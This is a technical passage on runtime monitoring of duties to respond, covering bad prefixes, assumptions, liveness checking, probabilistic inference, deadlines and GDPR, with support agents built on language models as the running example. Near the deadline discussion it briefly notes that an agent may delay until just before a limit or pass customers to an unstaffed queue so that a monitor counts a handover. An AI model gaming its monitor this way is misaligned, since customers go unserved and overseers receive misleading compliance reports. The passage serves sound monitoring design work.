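Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, represent a supervisor's knowledge as a set A of traces that can occur. A log proves a breach under A if every trace in A that begins with the log breaks the duty, and it proves fulfilment if every such trace satisfies the duty. If A contains all traces, these are the usual definitions of bad and good prefixes.

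For the clinic, let s be the shredding of the last copy. The supervisor knows that no release can follow it:

□(s → □¬c)

Under this assumption, the log r, s is a bad prefix, so a monitor can show that the duty is broken. The same is true of s, r, where the patient asks only after the shredding. The trace r, w, w, w, … also breaks the duty, because the clinic keeps the copy safe but never releases it. A monitor cannot detect this breach, though. The trace has no bad prefix, because the clinic could still release the copy after any finite number of waits.

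In one example, Henzinger and Saraç assume that a server that receives a second request before acknowledging the first will never acknowledge anything again. Any possible log can then continue with two requests in a row, which would prove a breach, so no log is ugly. In the support agent's log, nobody asks while another customer is waiting, so the verdict at minute 25 would still be inconclusive under this assumption.

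They also show that every property becomes a safety property under some assumption. For the eventual-compliance duty, one such assumption is that the agent always complies. The monitor then misses no breaches, because the supervisor has assumed there are none. An assumption helps only if there is separate evidence for it, such as an inventory of all copies or a proof about the agent's program.

Sometimes a supervisor doesn't know which of two assumptions is true. Suppose the agent marks a case as "escalated". In the old version of its program, a handover always follows this mark, but in the new version the mark removes the case from the queue by mistake, so a handover never follows. Knowing which version is running would settle the verdict on that request, but a supervisor who doesn't know can't report anything. Henzinger and Saraç prove that a property that is monitorable under each of two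 assumptions stays monitorable when either may be true, provided the two never lead to opposite verdicts in this way.

The supervisor should also check the assumption. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) points out that a monitor can test whether the observed events fit its model of the system. If the clinic releases the records after shredding "the only copy", there was another copy, and the supervisor has to withdraw the report of a breach.

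### A state that comes back

A supervisor who knows how the agent works can also sometimes conclude that it will never comply. Suppose the agent's next step depends only on its current state and its input, the input never changes, and the supervisor can see the whole state. A customer asks for a human at step 0. By step 9 the agent has not complied, and it is in the same state as at step 4, so it will repeat the same steps forever.

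After step 9, the agent has to do what it did after step 4, so it returns to the same state at steps 14, 19, 24 and so on, and never hands the case over. Under these assumptions, the log up to step 9 is a bad prefix.

Each condition is necessary. If the agent chooses at random, it may do something else after step 9. If the customer writes again, the new message may lead the agent out of the loop. If the supervisor sees only part of the state, the two moments may differ in the hidden part.

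Engineers use repeated states to check a design before anyone runs it. A model checker is a program that searches all possible runs of a model. Checking a safety property is comparatively simple, because the program only has to look for a state that the model must never reach. The search for a breach of "eventually" can also be finite if the model has finitely many states, because such a breach can then always take the shape of a lasso, a finite path that leads into a loop. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) use this fact in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, so the model checker only has to look for a loop in which the required event is missing.

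Their method adds some memory to the model:

1. At any one step, the model may save a copy of its current state. The model checker tries every possible choice of step.
2. A separate flag records whether the required event has occurred.
3. If the model reaches the saved state again and the flag is still off, the model checker has found a breach.

"The model never closes a loop with the flag off" is a safety property, and it holds exactly when the required event occurs in every run. For the eventual-compliance duty, the search must start at a request and look for a loop with no compliance since that request.

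Biere and colleagues illustrate the method with a counter that repeatedly runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The model also contains an unreachable state, −1, and the requirement is that the counter eventually reaches it. If the model saves state 0 at the start, it returns to that state after four steps without reaching −1, which proves the breach. They describe another version that saves no state and counts to five, the number of states in the model. They call it extremely inefficient because it always has to count to the end.

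A loop in a model proves only that the system *can* postpone forever. To conclude that the agent *will* postpone forever, a supervisor watching one run also has to know that the agent can't leave the loop.

### A limit of n steps

Repeated states also impose a limit on how long a finite system can take. Suppose a system has n states, where each state includes whether a request or compliance is occurring. Suppose also that the system can follow any sequence of its permitted steps, and that it eventually complies with every request in every run. Then it always complies within n steps of the request. The proof is by contradiction:

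1. Suppose that in some run, a request gets no compliance within n steps.
2. From the request to the nth step after it, the system passes through n + 1 states. Since only n different states exist, at least one occurs twice.
3. The steps between these two occurrences form a loop without compliance.
4. The system could repeat this loop forever. That is also a run, and the request in it never gets compliance.
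5. This contradicts the assumption that the system complies in every run.

Biere and colleagues say that if a single required event eventually occurs in every run, it occurs within as many steps as the model has states. Engineers who prove that such a system eventually complies have therefore also proved that it meets a deadline, although the duty does not include one.

Suppose a monitor watches a system with n states and sees a request go unanswered for n steps. What the monitor can conclude depends on how the system chooses its next step.

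| How the system chooses its next step | What n steps without compliance prove |
|---|---|
| The current state determines it, and the input is constant | The system will never comply |
| It can choose, and every sequence of choices is possible | The system can postpone forever, but may still comply in this run |
| It can choose, but only fair sequences are possible | Neither |

In the first case, the supervisor only needs to know how many states there are, not see them. In the second, the supervisor has found a fault in the design. That refutes an engineer's claim that the system always complies, but it doesn't prove a breach in this run.

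Fairness removes the limit because it rules out step 4 of the proof. Suppose an agent with a pending request can either wait or hand the case over at each step, and under fairness it cannot wait forever. This agent needs only two states, "waiting" and "handed over". It always complies, but it can wait any finite number of steps first.

Biere and colleagues therefore treat fairness separately. In their example, two tasks each have to count from 0 to 7, but only one can move at each step. If one task gets every turn, the other never reaches 7. Their method treats a loop as a breach only if both tasks get a turn within it, so it excludes a loop in which one task gets every turn.

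A similar limit exists for some systems with infinitely many states. In *Obligations and Their Interaction with Programs*, Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2007) consider systems with only finitely many possible next steps from each state. If every run of such a system settles a duty after finitely many steps, by permanently fulfilling or breaking it, then there is a fixed number of steps within which every run settles it.

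The reason is Kőnig's lemma. Suppose there were no such number, so that the duty could stay open arbitrarily long. There are only finitely many possible first steps, so at least one of them must let the duty stay open arbitrarily long. The same holds for every later step. Always following such a step gives an infinite run in which the duty is never settled. As before, the argument works only if this run is possible, and a fairness assumption may rule it out.

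The limit of n steps is rarely useful because n is usually enormous. A program with m bits of memory can have 2^m states. At a billion steps per second, a program with only 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years to reach that limit. Comparing states can reveal a loop much sooner, because an agent that keeps retrying the same failed operation may return to an earlier state after a few steps. But this doesn't work if the state includes a clock that never resets, because then no state repeats.

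Without a limit on time and memory, even reading the agent's code cannot always show whether it will eventually answer every customer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no procedure can confirm every program that does, or every program that leaves some customer unanswered.

### Agents that use language models

A language model usually chooses each token, a small piece of text, at random according to probabilities it calculates. An agent that uses one can therefore return to an earlier state and then act differently. If it has a 10% chance of handing the case over each time it goes through the loop, the probability that it stays in the loop forever is zero. In that case, finding the agent in the same state again is no evidence that it will never comply.

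The agent is also unlikely to return to exactly the same state, because the model's input, or *context*, grows. The context usually contains the earlier conversation and a record of what the agent has done. If the agent tries the same failed operation five times, its context contains four failures at the fifth attempt but none at the first, so its state is different even though its behaviour looks the same.

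The context can't grow forever, so the software eventually has to delete or shorten old text. A state can then repeat in principle. But if the context holds 100,000 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470,000 possible full contexts. The limit of n steps still exists for an agent without randomness, but it is too long to wait for in practice.

The supervisor also can't see everything that affects the agent. The agent may keep notes in a file or depend on another company's server. Suppose its program hands a case over after ten failed attempts and keeps the count in a variable that doesn't appear in the log. After nine identical failed attempts, the log looks like a loop, but the program will hand the case over after one more failure. A monitor may report a breach only if compliance is impossible in every hidden state that fits the log.

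In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta build monitors that use a model of the system to infer its hidden states and what may happen next. In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) study the same problem for systems with time limits. Both approaches need a description of the system, and it is hard to describe everything a language model might do.

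The ordinary program that runs the language model is often easier to describe than the model itself. Suppose engineers prove that this program calls the model at most 20 times per case and then transfers the case to a human, whatever the model has written. The supervisor then knows, without predicting the model's output, that a handover will come as long as the program keeps running.

### One test for failure and one for fulfilment

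If a monitor can't decide whether an agent fulfils a duty, a company can replace the duty with two properties that are easier to monitor. One is the safety closure, the smallest safety property that contains the duty. The other is the largest guarantee property inside the duty, which Dougherty and colleagues call the *interior*. An agent that breaks the safety closure has also broken the duty, and an agent that satisfies the interior has also fulfilled it.

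Dougherty and colleagues define the safety closure and the interior relative to the runs the system can produce, so knowledge of the system can improve both tests. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, prove that the two tests lose no verdicts. A log is bad for the safety closure exactly when it is bad for the duty, and good for the interior exactly when it is good for the duty. But Xu and Fong (2012) note in *The Specification and Compilation of Obligation Policies for Program Monitoring* that some traces may never get a verdict from either test.

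If every continuation is possible, a monitor cannot classify any trace under the eventual-compliance duty. The safety closure contains every trace, so the monitor can never establish that an agent has broken the duty, and the interior is empty, so it can never establish that an agent has fulfilled it. Ferrando and Cardoso get the same result for a rover that has to inspect one particular tank infinitely often. The monitor they generate for this rule outputs "give up" before the rover has done anything.

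The tests are more useful for the clinic. Suppose the supervisor knows that the clinic can't release the patient's records after it has destroyed the only copy, and that the patient can't make any more requests after the clinic closes her file. The verdict then depends on which of these events have happened and whether a request is pending.

| What has happened | No request pending | Request pending |
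|---|---|---|
| Neither event | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| File closed | satisfied | inconclusive |
| Copy destroyed | inconclusive | violated |
| Both events | satisfied | violated |

If the clinic has destroyed the copy but no request is pending, the patient can still make a request that the clinic can't fulfil, or the clinic can close her file before she makes one. If the clinic has closed the file while a request is pending, it can still release the records, but it may never do so.

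A monitor still never reaches a verdict on two kinds of trace. In the first, the patient keeps making requests and the clinic answers every one, so it fulfils its duty. In the second, she makes a single request and the clinic keeps the copy but never releases it, so it breaks its duty.

A supervisor can also use the two tests to decide when to stop monitoring. Ciccone and colleagues point out that once a log is good for the safety closure, the monitor will never report a breach. A supervisor waiting only for that report can then stop, although the agent may still break the duty without any log proving it. Ciccone and colleagues also combine the two tests into a single monitor that stops as soon as it can no longer reach either verdict. Under the assumptions about the clinic, this monitor never stops for that reason, because the clinic can always close the file or destroy the copy.

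### How likely is it that the agent will never comply?

A supervisor who doesn't need certainty can use the length of the wait as evidence. In an example with invented numbers, the supervisor thinks, before the customer asks, that there is a 5% chance the agent will never comply. An agent that will eventually comply has a 10% chance of doing so at each step, regardless of how long the customer has already waited. The customer asks, and 50 steps pass without a handover.

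Of 1,000 such requests, about 50 will never get a handover. Of the other 950, about 0.5% (0.9^50), or about five, will still be waiting after 50 steps. About 50 of the 55 customers still waiting will therefore never reach a human, which is a probability of about 91%.

The general formula for n steps without a handover follows from Bayes' rule:

P(never | n silent steps) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^n)

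| Steps without a handover | Probability that the agent will never comply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 99.95% |

The probability never reaches 100%, so this doesn't contradict the proof that no log can show a breach. If the agent hands the case over at step 51, it has fulfilled its duty, and the supervisor's estimate was still reasonable, because about five of the 55 waiting customers were expected to reach a human.

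The result depends on the supervisor's starting probability of 5%. Starting at 1% would give a probability of 66% after 50 steps instead of 91%, and starting at 0.1% would give 16%. A supervisor who starts at zero, because engineers have proved that the agent always complies, stays at zero however long the customer waits.

It depends even more on the assumed response times. The next table keeps the initial 5% and changes only the response times the supervisor expects from agents that do comply.

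| Assumption about agents that comply | "Never" after 50 steps | "Never" after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance at each step | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 5% chance at each step | 41% | 99.9% |
| 1% chance at each step | 8% | 28% |
| 90% of agents have a 10% chance at each step, the rest a 1% chance | 45% | 80% |
| Chance of 1/2 at step 1, 1/3 at step 2, 1/4 at step 3 and so on | 73% | 91% |
| All comply at exactly step 60 | 5% | 100% |

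The fourth row differs from the first only in that one complying agent in ten is slow, but this halves the result after 50 steps. The quick agents have nearly all complied by then, so most complying agents that are still silent are slow. A supervisor who knows only the average response time could easily miss this.

In the last row, the supervisor learns nothing from the first 59 silent steps, because every agent would be silent for that long. This can happen if human staff start work only at a fixed time. After step 60, the supervisor is certain, but only because the assumption sets a latest time for compliance, just as a deadline would.

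Under any one of these assumptions, the probability that the agent will never comply approaches 100% if the silence continues. Let S(n) be the share of complying agents that are still silent after n steps. Since every complying agent complies at some time, S(n) approaches zero as n grows, and so does the chance that the silent agent is one of them. But no number of steps is enough for every assumption, because however long the supervisor has waited, we can assume that complying agents are so slow that nearly all would still be silent.

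The supervisor therefore needs data on response times, and these data can be misleading. If the company calculates response times only from requests the agent has already answered, it leaves out the slowest answers, because those haven't come yet. The agent then looks faster than it is, and the supervisor becomes too confident that a silent agent will never comply.

The initial 5% is also hard to measure, because no log shows that an agent will never comply. Completed runs are better evidence, since a request still pending at the real end of a run will never be answered. But their results apply to the current agent only if its runs are similar.

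A supervisor who acts on these estimates has to decide how high the probability must be before stepping in. With the numbers from the first example, a threshold of 90% means that the supervisor steps in after 49 silent steps. This limits how long the supervisor waits, but an agent that is still silent at that point has not broken its duty.

### Measuring the wait

At minute 25, a supervisor can prove from the example log that the second customer has waited at least 15 minutes. The proof needs no deadline, model of the agent or probabilities. Henzinger and colleagues treat response times as *quantitative properties*, which assign each trace a number instead of "true" or "false". A supervisor can then ask which claims about that number a finite log can refute.

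| Quantity | Claim that a log can refute | What the example log refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait | No customer waits more than v minutes | Every v below 15 |
| Shortest wait | Every customer waits at least v minutes | Every v above 7 |
| Long-run average wait | None | Nothing |

As the log gets longer, the longest wait never falls and the shortest never rises. So if a claim in the table about either of them is wrong, some finite log refutes it.

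Henzinger and Saraç calculate a running average of waiting times, which can fall as well as rise. It includes the current wait of a pending request. Over the seven events of the example log, the average is 0, 3, 7, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 11 minutes. It falls from 7 to 3.5 at minute 10 because the new customer has only just started waiting.

No finite log limits the long-run average. Suppose the second customer reaches a human at minute 26, and the next 1,000 customers each wait 1 minute. The average then falls from 11.5 minutes to just over 1 minute. If they each wait an hour instead, it rises to nearly 60 minutes. As more customers ask, the waits the supervisor has already seen affect the average less and less.

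A high average wait doesn't show that the eventual-compliance duty has been broken either. In the earlier trace with waits of 1, 2, 3 minutes and so on, both the average and the longest wait grow without limit, although every customer reaches a human.

To measure the longest wait exactly, a monitor needs little more than one counter for the current wait and another for the longest so far. But these counters must be able to grow without limit. Henzinger and Saraç show that a monitor with a fixed number of states can count only up to some maximum, and that each additional state lets it count one step further. If an agent postpones forever and the monitor can count only to 1,000, the monitor will keep reporting a wait of 1,000 steps. That is still a correct lower bound, but the supervisor can no longer see that the wait is growing.

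Henzinger and Saraç also describe a more pessimistic monitor, which outputs "infinite" while any request is pending and otherwise outputs the longest wait so far. For the example log at minute 25, the ordinary monitor outputs 15 minutes and the pessimistic one outputs "infinite". The longest wait in the whole trace may be either value or anything in between. If the agent hands the case over at minute 26, both monitors output 16 minutes until the next customer asks.

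## Whether adding a deadline changes the duty

Without a deadline, a supervisor can prove that the second customer has waited at least 15 minutes, but not that the agent has broken its duty. A company can solve this problem by setting a deadline. There is a simple argument that it should do so for every duty to respond:

1. Nobody can enforce a duty by sanction unless somebody can show that the agent has broken it.
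2. While the agent may keep running, no log can show a breach of a duty to comply eventually.
3. If the duty has a deadline, a log can show every breach.
4. Companies should be able to enforce duties to respond by sanction.
5. So duties to respond should have deadlines.

Hilty, Basin and Pretschner take a similar view in *On Obligations*. They deliberately left liveness properties out of their formal language for data protection rules. Their reason is that such properties seem to have no practical relevance for privacy, since people generally set a time limit.

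Their definition of a breach also assumes the first premise. They count a duty as violated only once the log is a bad prefix for it, so the agent that postpones forever never violates the eventual-compliance duty by their definition. This works well for deciding when to impose a penalty, since a penalty has to come at a particular moment, but less well for deciding whether an agent did what it should.

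The first premise is also too strong. A company can act on a high probability that the agent will never answer. It can also put a price on delay without a deadline or a breach, for instance by paying customers a small sum for every hour they wait.

The fourth premise leaves out other ways to ensure that a duty is met. If engineers have proved that the agent's program always hands the case over, the company may not need sanctions.

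Even if every premise is true, the argument is only a reason for a company to impose a duty with a deadline. It doesn't show that the agent already had such a duty. Whether the stricter duty is an improvement depends on whether the original duty allowed a delay of any length.

### People in the water who will not drown

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and in the main version they soon drown unless the robot pulls them out. In another version, they cannot get out by themselves but do not drown. Dargasz concludes that the duty to rescue them in that version is not time-sensitive and is a liveness property.

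Engineers can make the robot behave better with a *shield*, a filter that blocks its unsafe actions. A shield can stop the robot from pushing somebody off the bridge, because a single action does the harm. But delivering one more package never makes a later rescue impossible, so the shield never blocks a delivery, and the robot can go on delivering forever. Dargasz therefore argues that duties of this kind need methods beyond safe reinforcement learning, the field that shields come from.

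Suppose the robot delivers packages for a year before it rescues anybody. It has fulfilled the eventual duty, but it seems to have wronged the people in the water, who have been cold and frightened and have lost a year of their lives. Assuming that they don't drown rules out only one of the harms of waiting. If a year's delay wrongs them, a monitor can detect the wrong from a finite log, so □(r → ◇c) is not the right formula for what the robot owes them.

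We could defend the formula by removing the other harms of waiting too. Suppose the people sleep in the water, do not age, and have nobody who misses them. A rescue next year would then be as good for them as a rescue today, and they would lose something only if the robot never came. In this version the eventual duty seems right. But waiting nearly always leaves customers and patients worse off.

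If the delay wrongs the people in the water, the duty may be to rescue them as soon as possible. *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (Dignum and Kuiper, 1997) notes that an agent usually has to fulfil an obligation either before a deadline or as soon as possible. Under the second kind, the robot may not start another delivery while somebody is in the water and it is able to help. The first such delivery is a provable breach, even though the rule contains no number. The log must also record when the robot was able to help, because the robot does nothing wrong if somebody standing on the bridge blocks its way.

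The duty may instead have had an unstated deadline. Nobody can name the exact minute at which the wait becomes a breach, but a supervisor may not need to know it. Suppose reasonable people would put the limit somewhere between 10 minutes and one day. They would all accept a wait of 5 minutes, disagree about a wait of 2 hours, and consider a wait of 2 days a breach. A log that shows a wait of 2 days is therefore a bad prefix, wherever in that range the limit lies.

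The earlier duty with an unstated deadline had no bad prefixes because any number, however large, could be the limit. A monitor can prove some breaches of a vague deadline if people agree on an outer limit. If they agree on one in the bridge case, a one-day deadline only states what the robot already had to do, but a 10-minute deadline may require more.

With a deadline, a monitor can detect that the robot didn't rescue someone in time, but the robot still has to learn how to carry out a rescue. Even in the version where people drown, Dargasz doubts that the duty to rescue them fits the idea of a constraint, because the robot has to stop one task and start another.

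### What the agent owes after the deadline

Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, use deontic logic (the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition) to distinguish deadlines by what happens to the duty once they pass. The duty to submit a conference paper lapses at the deadline because submitting it later achieves nothing, but a driver who has not paid a traffic fine by the end of the month still has to pay it.

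A missed deadline can also create a duty to repair the damage, as under the compensation constraints of De Giacomo and colleagues. Logicians call this a *contrary-to-duty* obligation. Thion and Le Métayer, in *FLAVOR*, include such obligations in a language for checking legal rules after the fact. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, treat a regulation as a primary obligation followed by a chain of compensations. A missed deadline can both bring a sanction and leave the original duty in force, and *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (2007) classifies deadlines partly by these two features.

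In the example log, the second customer should have reached a human by minute 20. The type of deadline determines what the agent owes that customer at minute 25.

| What happens when the deadline passes | What the agent owes at minute 25 |
|---|---|
| The duty lapses | Nothing |
| The duty persists | A handover |
| A duty to repair replaces it | A refund, for example |
| The duty persists and a duty to repair is added | A handover and a refund |

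The formula □(r → ◇≤10 c) does not distinguish between these cases. After minute 20, no continuation of the log satisfies it, so a handover at minute 26 is no better under it than permanent silence. An agent designed only to satisfy this formula has no reason to answer a customer whose deadline has passed, though it would under the eventual-compliance duty. Replacing "eventually" with a deadline can therefore leave the customers who have waited longest worse off.

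Dignum and colleagues also ask what an agent owes if the deadline never comes. This can happen because they treat a deadline as any condition that may become true, such as the closing of a case, and not necessarily as a clock time. They consider three answers:

- Such an obligation is impossible.
- The obligation exists but is void, because there is never a moment at which anybody evaluates whether the agent has complied.
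- The agent must still comply at some time, however late.

The second answer extends the first premise of the argument for deadlines by treating a duty as having no force if nobody can ever catch the agent breaking it. The third answer is the eventual-compliance duty, which Dignum and colleagues explain by saying that a badly defined deadline doesn't let the agent postpone its duty forever.

Neither of their two formal definitions adopts the third answer. In the simpler one, an agent has to achieve something before a deadline if a violation occurs in every future where the deadline arrives before the agent has achieved it. This makes an obligation void if the deadline never comes. Oddly, it also means that if the support agent is certain to greet every customer within an hour, it counts as obliged to do so, because no future contains a missed greeting and the condition holds trivially.

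Their second definition avoids this by requiring that the deadline occur and that a violation follow only if the agent misses it. The duty then ends at the deadline, but a violation lasts forever. Dignum and colleagues admit that this fits poorly with common practice, in which people can make up for a violation by accepting a sanction.

### How to write "late but still owed"

A company might try to keep the duty alive after the deadline by requiring both things at once:

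□(r → ◇≤10 c) ∧ □(r → ◇c)

But every trace that satisfies the first half also satisfies the second, so the combined formula is the same property as the deadline alone. The company instead needs two duties with separate verdicts. Suppose a clock outside the agent records an event v whenever a request has gone unanswered for more than 10 minutes. The two duties are then

□(r → ◇≤10 c)

□(v → ◇c)

The first requires the agent to answer in time, and the second requires it to answer a late request eventually. If we extend the example log with a handover at minute 26, a monitor with provisional verdicts gives the following results.

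| Minute | Event | Answer within 10 minutes | Answer late requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | other work (w) | presumably false | presumably true |
| just after 20 | deadline missed (v) | violated | presumably false |
| 25 | other work (w) | violated | presumably false |
| 26 | compliance (c) | violated | presumably true |

At minute 26, the supervisor can see both that the agent missed the deadline and that no late request is waiting any more.

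The second duty has no deadline, so the supervisor can't prove a breach of it from any log. The company could add a deadline, for example by requiring a handover within 20 minutes of v. The supervisor could then prove a breach just after minute 40, but the company would have to decide again what the agent owes from then on. It could let the duty lapse, leave it open without a limit, or impose a new penalty for every further hour, which creates an endless series of deadlines. With hourly penalties, the supervisor could prove one breach after another, but still couldn't prove that the customer will never reach a human.

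A company may be tempted to put the deadline and the compensation into one formula. With p for a refund, it could require a handover within 10 minutes, or a handover and a refund within 30:

□(r → (◇≤10 c ∨ (◇≤30 c ∧ ◇≤30 p)))

A handover at minute 25 with a refund satisfies this formula as well as a handover at minute 1. That result is right if the company regards the refund as the price of slow service. If it regards lateness as a wrong that the refund only partly compensates for, it also needs the separate verdict on the 10-minute rule.

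The record of a violation should also show which duty the agent broke. Dignum and colleagues use the example of rent, where each month brings a new obligation and a payment has to count towards the right one. They suggest giving each obligation a unique identifier, which for the support agent could be the customer's name. But they point out that this hides conflicts between related duties. In their example, somebody has to pay a conference fee, and then a budget cut prohibits all conference payments. If the two rules have unrelated identifiers, the logic no longer shows that they conflict.

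### When the supervisor cannot see the answer

The third premise of the argument for deadlines assumes that the supervisor can see whether the agent has complied. Hilty and colleagues study duties for which the supervisor cannot see this. In their main example, one government agency lets another use a citizen's record on condition that the second agency delete it within 90 days. The deletion takes place on the second agency's own computers, so on day 91 the first agency's log looks the same whether or not the record is gone. Even though the deadline has passed, the log cannot show whether the second agency complied.

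Hilty and colleagues replace the hidden duty with steps that the first agency can observe or carry out itself:

1. Before it receives the record, the second agency agrees to an audit and to a penalty if it breaks the rule.
2. After 90 days, the first agency can ask an independent auditor to check whether the record is gone.
3. If the auditor reports a violation, the first agency imposes the penalty.

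This catches every breach only if the auditor can reliably find undeleted data and the first agency orders an audit every time the record is still there. To save money, the first agency may order audits at random instead. Some breaches then go undetected, and success depends on whether the threat of a penalty deters the second agency. Hilty and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules usually only approximate the original one.

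The second agency could also commit to delivering evidence from a trusted auditor without waiting for a request. Another option is to release the record only inside software that restricts its use, but somebody could still copy what appears on the screen.

The deadline remains useful because it sets the day from which an audit can prove a breach. An auditor who finds the record on day 60, before the deadline, has not found a breach. If the rule only required deletion "eventually", finding the record would not prove a breach on any day.

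### The right to erasure in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; European Union, 2016) combines a vague time limit with a fixed one. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, for example that the organisation no longer needs the data. Article 12(3) separately requires the organisation to tell the person what action it has taken, without undue delay and in any event within one month of receiving the request. The organisation can extend this period by two further months where necessary, given the complexity and number of the requests, but it must tell the person about the extension within the first month and give reasons.

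If the organisation does not act on the request, Article 12(4) requires it to explain why within one month and to tell the person how to complain. We can write this duty with four kinds of event: a request (r), information on the action taken (i), an explanation of a refusal (f), and a notice of extension with reasons (n).

□(r → (◇≤1 month (i ∨ f) ∨ (◇≤1 month n ∧ ◇≤3 months i)))

This formula is a safety property, because three months after any request it is clear whether the organisation has satisfied the formula. Suppose a request arrives on 3 September. If the organisation has sent nothing by the end of the first month, the log is a bad prefix. If it announced an extension on 20 September, a missing answer becomes a provable breach only in December. On a literal reading, the extension doesn't apply to refusals, so an organisation that announces an extension and then refuses in the second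 month is also late.

Article 17 is harder to formalise. Let q be a request for erasure that the organisation has to grant, and let del be the erasure. The formula □(q → ◇del) is too weak, because a delay can be undue even if the erasure eventually happens. A better version is □(q → ◇≤u del), where u is the longest delay that is not undue in the particular case. The regulation gives no number for u, so the duty resembles the vague deadline in the bridge case. A log proves a breach only when the wait exceeds every defensible value of u.

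It is unclear whether one month is such an outer limit. The organisation can hardly inform somebody about an erasure that has not happened, which suggests it must erase the data before the information is due. Recital 59, which activeMind.legal reprints, also requires organisations to respond to requests within one month at the latest. But an organisation could "respond" by announcing that it will erase the data the following week, and Article 17 itself doesn't mention a month.

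| Duty | Formula | Can a log prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the data, if we ignore the word "undue" | □(q → ◇del) | No |
| Erase the data without undue delay | □(q → ◇≤u del) | Yes, once the wait exceeds every defensible u |
| Inform the person or announce an extension | The formula with i, f and n | Yes, after one or three months |

The regulation therefore resembles the earlier duty to acknowledge every request within 5 minutes and eventually comply with it. A monitor that checks only for messages cannot tell whether an organisation that promptly reports an erasure has erased anything. Neither can the person who asked, who receives the message but cannot see the organisation's computers. The data protection authorities can investigate further, since Article 58 allows them to carry out audits and demand access to data and premises.

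Article 58 also shows that the duty persists after a breach. An authority can order the organisation to comply with the request or to erase the data, and it can impose a fine as well as or instead of such an order. It can also order an organisation to bring its processing into line with the regulation within a specified period. Such an order replaces a vague limit with a date, so a breach of the order is easy to prove. This weakens the argument for deadlines, because a duty does not need a fixed deadline from the start if somebody can set one later.

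Even the one-month limit leaves room for dispute. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many people have accused companies of missing it, sometimes by only a day or two. Mishcon de Reya (2019), in *ICO change to guidance on Subject Access Request time limits*, reports that the British regulator used to count the month from the day after an organisation received the request, but now counts from the day of receipt. The last day to answer a request received on 3 September therefore moved from 4 October to 3 October, although the wording of the regulation stayed the same.

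The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?* explains that an organisation doesn't need anyone's permission to extend the response period. A monitor can check that the notice of extension arrived in time and gave reasons, but not whether the extension was necessary, because that depends on how complex the request was, which the log doesn't record.

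### Choosing the limit

Any deadline a company sets for its support agent has a drawback. An invented example shows how the results depend on the limit. The agent receives 10,000 requests and never answers 50 of them. It answers 99% of the other 9,950 within 20 minutes, 99.9% within 2 hours, 99.99% within a day, and all of them within a week.

| Limit | Late answers reported | Missing answers reported | Share of reports about missing answers |
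|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | about 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 hours | about 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 1 day | about 1 | 50 | 98% |
| 5 years | 0 | 50 | 100% |

With a 20-minute limit, the monitor reports 1% of the requests that the agent answers, and these make up two thirds of all reports. If the company only minds when customers get no answer at all, the deadline makes about 100 acceptable answers count as breaches.

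In this example, every answer that ever comes arrives within a week, so any longer limit only delays the reports. With a 5-year limit, every report concerns a customer who will never get an answer, but somebody has to keep the log and the clock running for five years, and the company may no longer exist by then, so a breach that is provable in principle can hardly be proved in practice.

The company can avoid part of this trade-off by setting two limits. If the agent has not responded after 20 minutes, a human checks the case, but the delay does not count as a breach. The agent breaks its duty only if it still has not responded after a day. The first limit is only meant to get customers help quickly, so some unnecessary checks do little harm. The second can be based on how long customers can fairly be made to wait.

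A deadline can also be too short to meet. Dignum and colleagues note that an agent needs some time to decide and act, so under both of their definitions an agent inevitably breaks a duty whose deadline has already arrived when the duty begins. A limit shorter than the fastest possible handover has the same effect, and the monitor's reports then show only that the company set the limit too short.

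Response times measured before the company sets a limit may also be poor predictors of response times afterwards. Under a 20-minute rule, a handover at minute 19 counts the same as one at minute 1, so an agent that used to answer quickly may start leaving cases until shortly before the deadline. It may also transfer a customer to an unstaffed queue at minute 20 if the monitor counts that as a handover.

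The company could copy the GDPR and let the agent extend its own deadline. The agent would have 20 minutes to hand the case over or tell the customer why it needs longer, and at most 2 hours in total. If the agent sends a notice in each of the roughly 100 slow cases, the monitor reports only about 10 of them. The monitor still reports the 50 missing answers after 20 minutes, as long as the agent sends no notice in those cases.

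But if the agent automatically sends every customer a notice, the deadline becomes 2 hours for everybody. The monitor cannot judge whether the reasons are good, so a human would have to read some of them. The monitor can count the notices, though, so an agent that asks for more time in most cases is easy to spot.

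## What monitors for AI agents check

An agent built on a language model acts mostly through *tool calls*, in which the model writes the name of a program and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the program. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published rules for such agents and monitors that check whether the agents follow them. Most of these rules limit what an agent may do next. They are less useful to a company that wants to know whether its support agent ever answers customers, because few of them are duties to respond, and those few have no deadline in clock time.

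### Fifteen duties to respond, none with a deadline

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, list 30 properties for systems in which a "host" agent takes a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents or tools. They wrote the list for verifying designs. Its rules therefore describe two models, one of the host agent and one of a sub-task that moves through states such as "ready", "in progress" and "failed". The first property is that every user prompt eventually gets a response:

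AG(Req → AF Resp)

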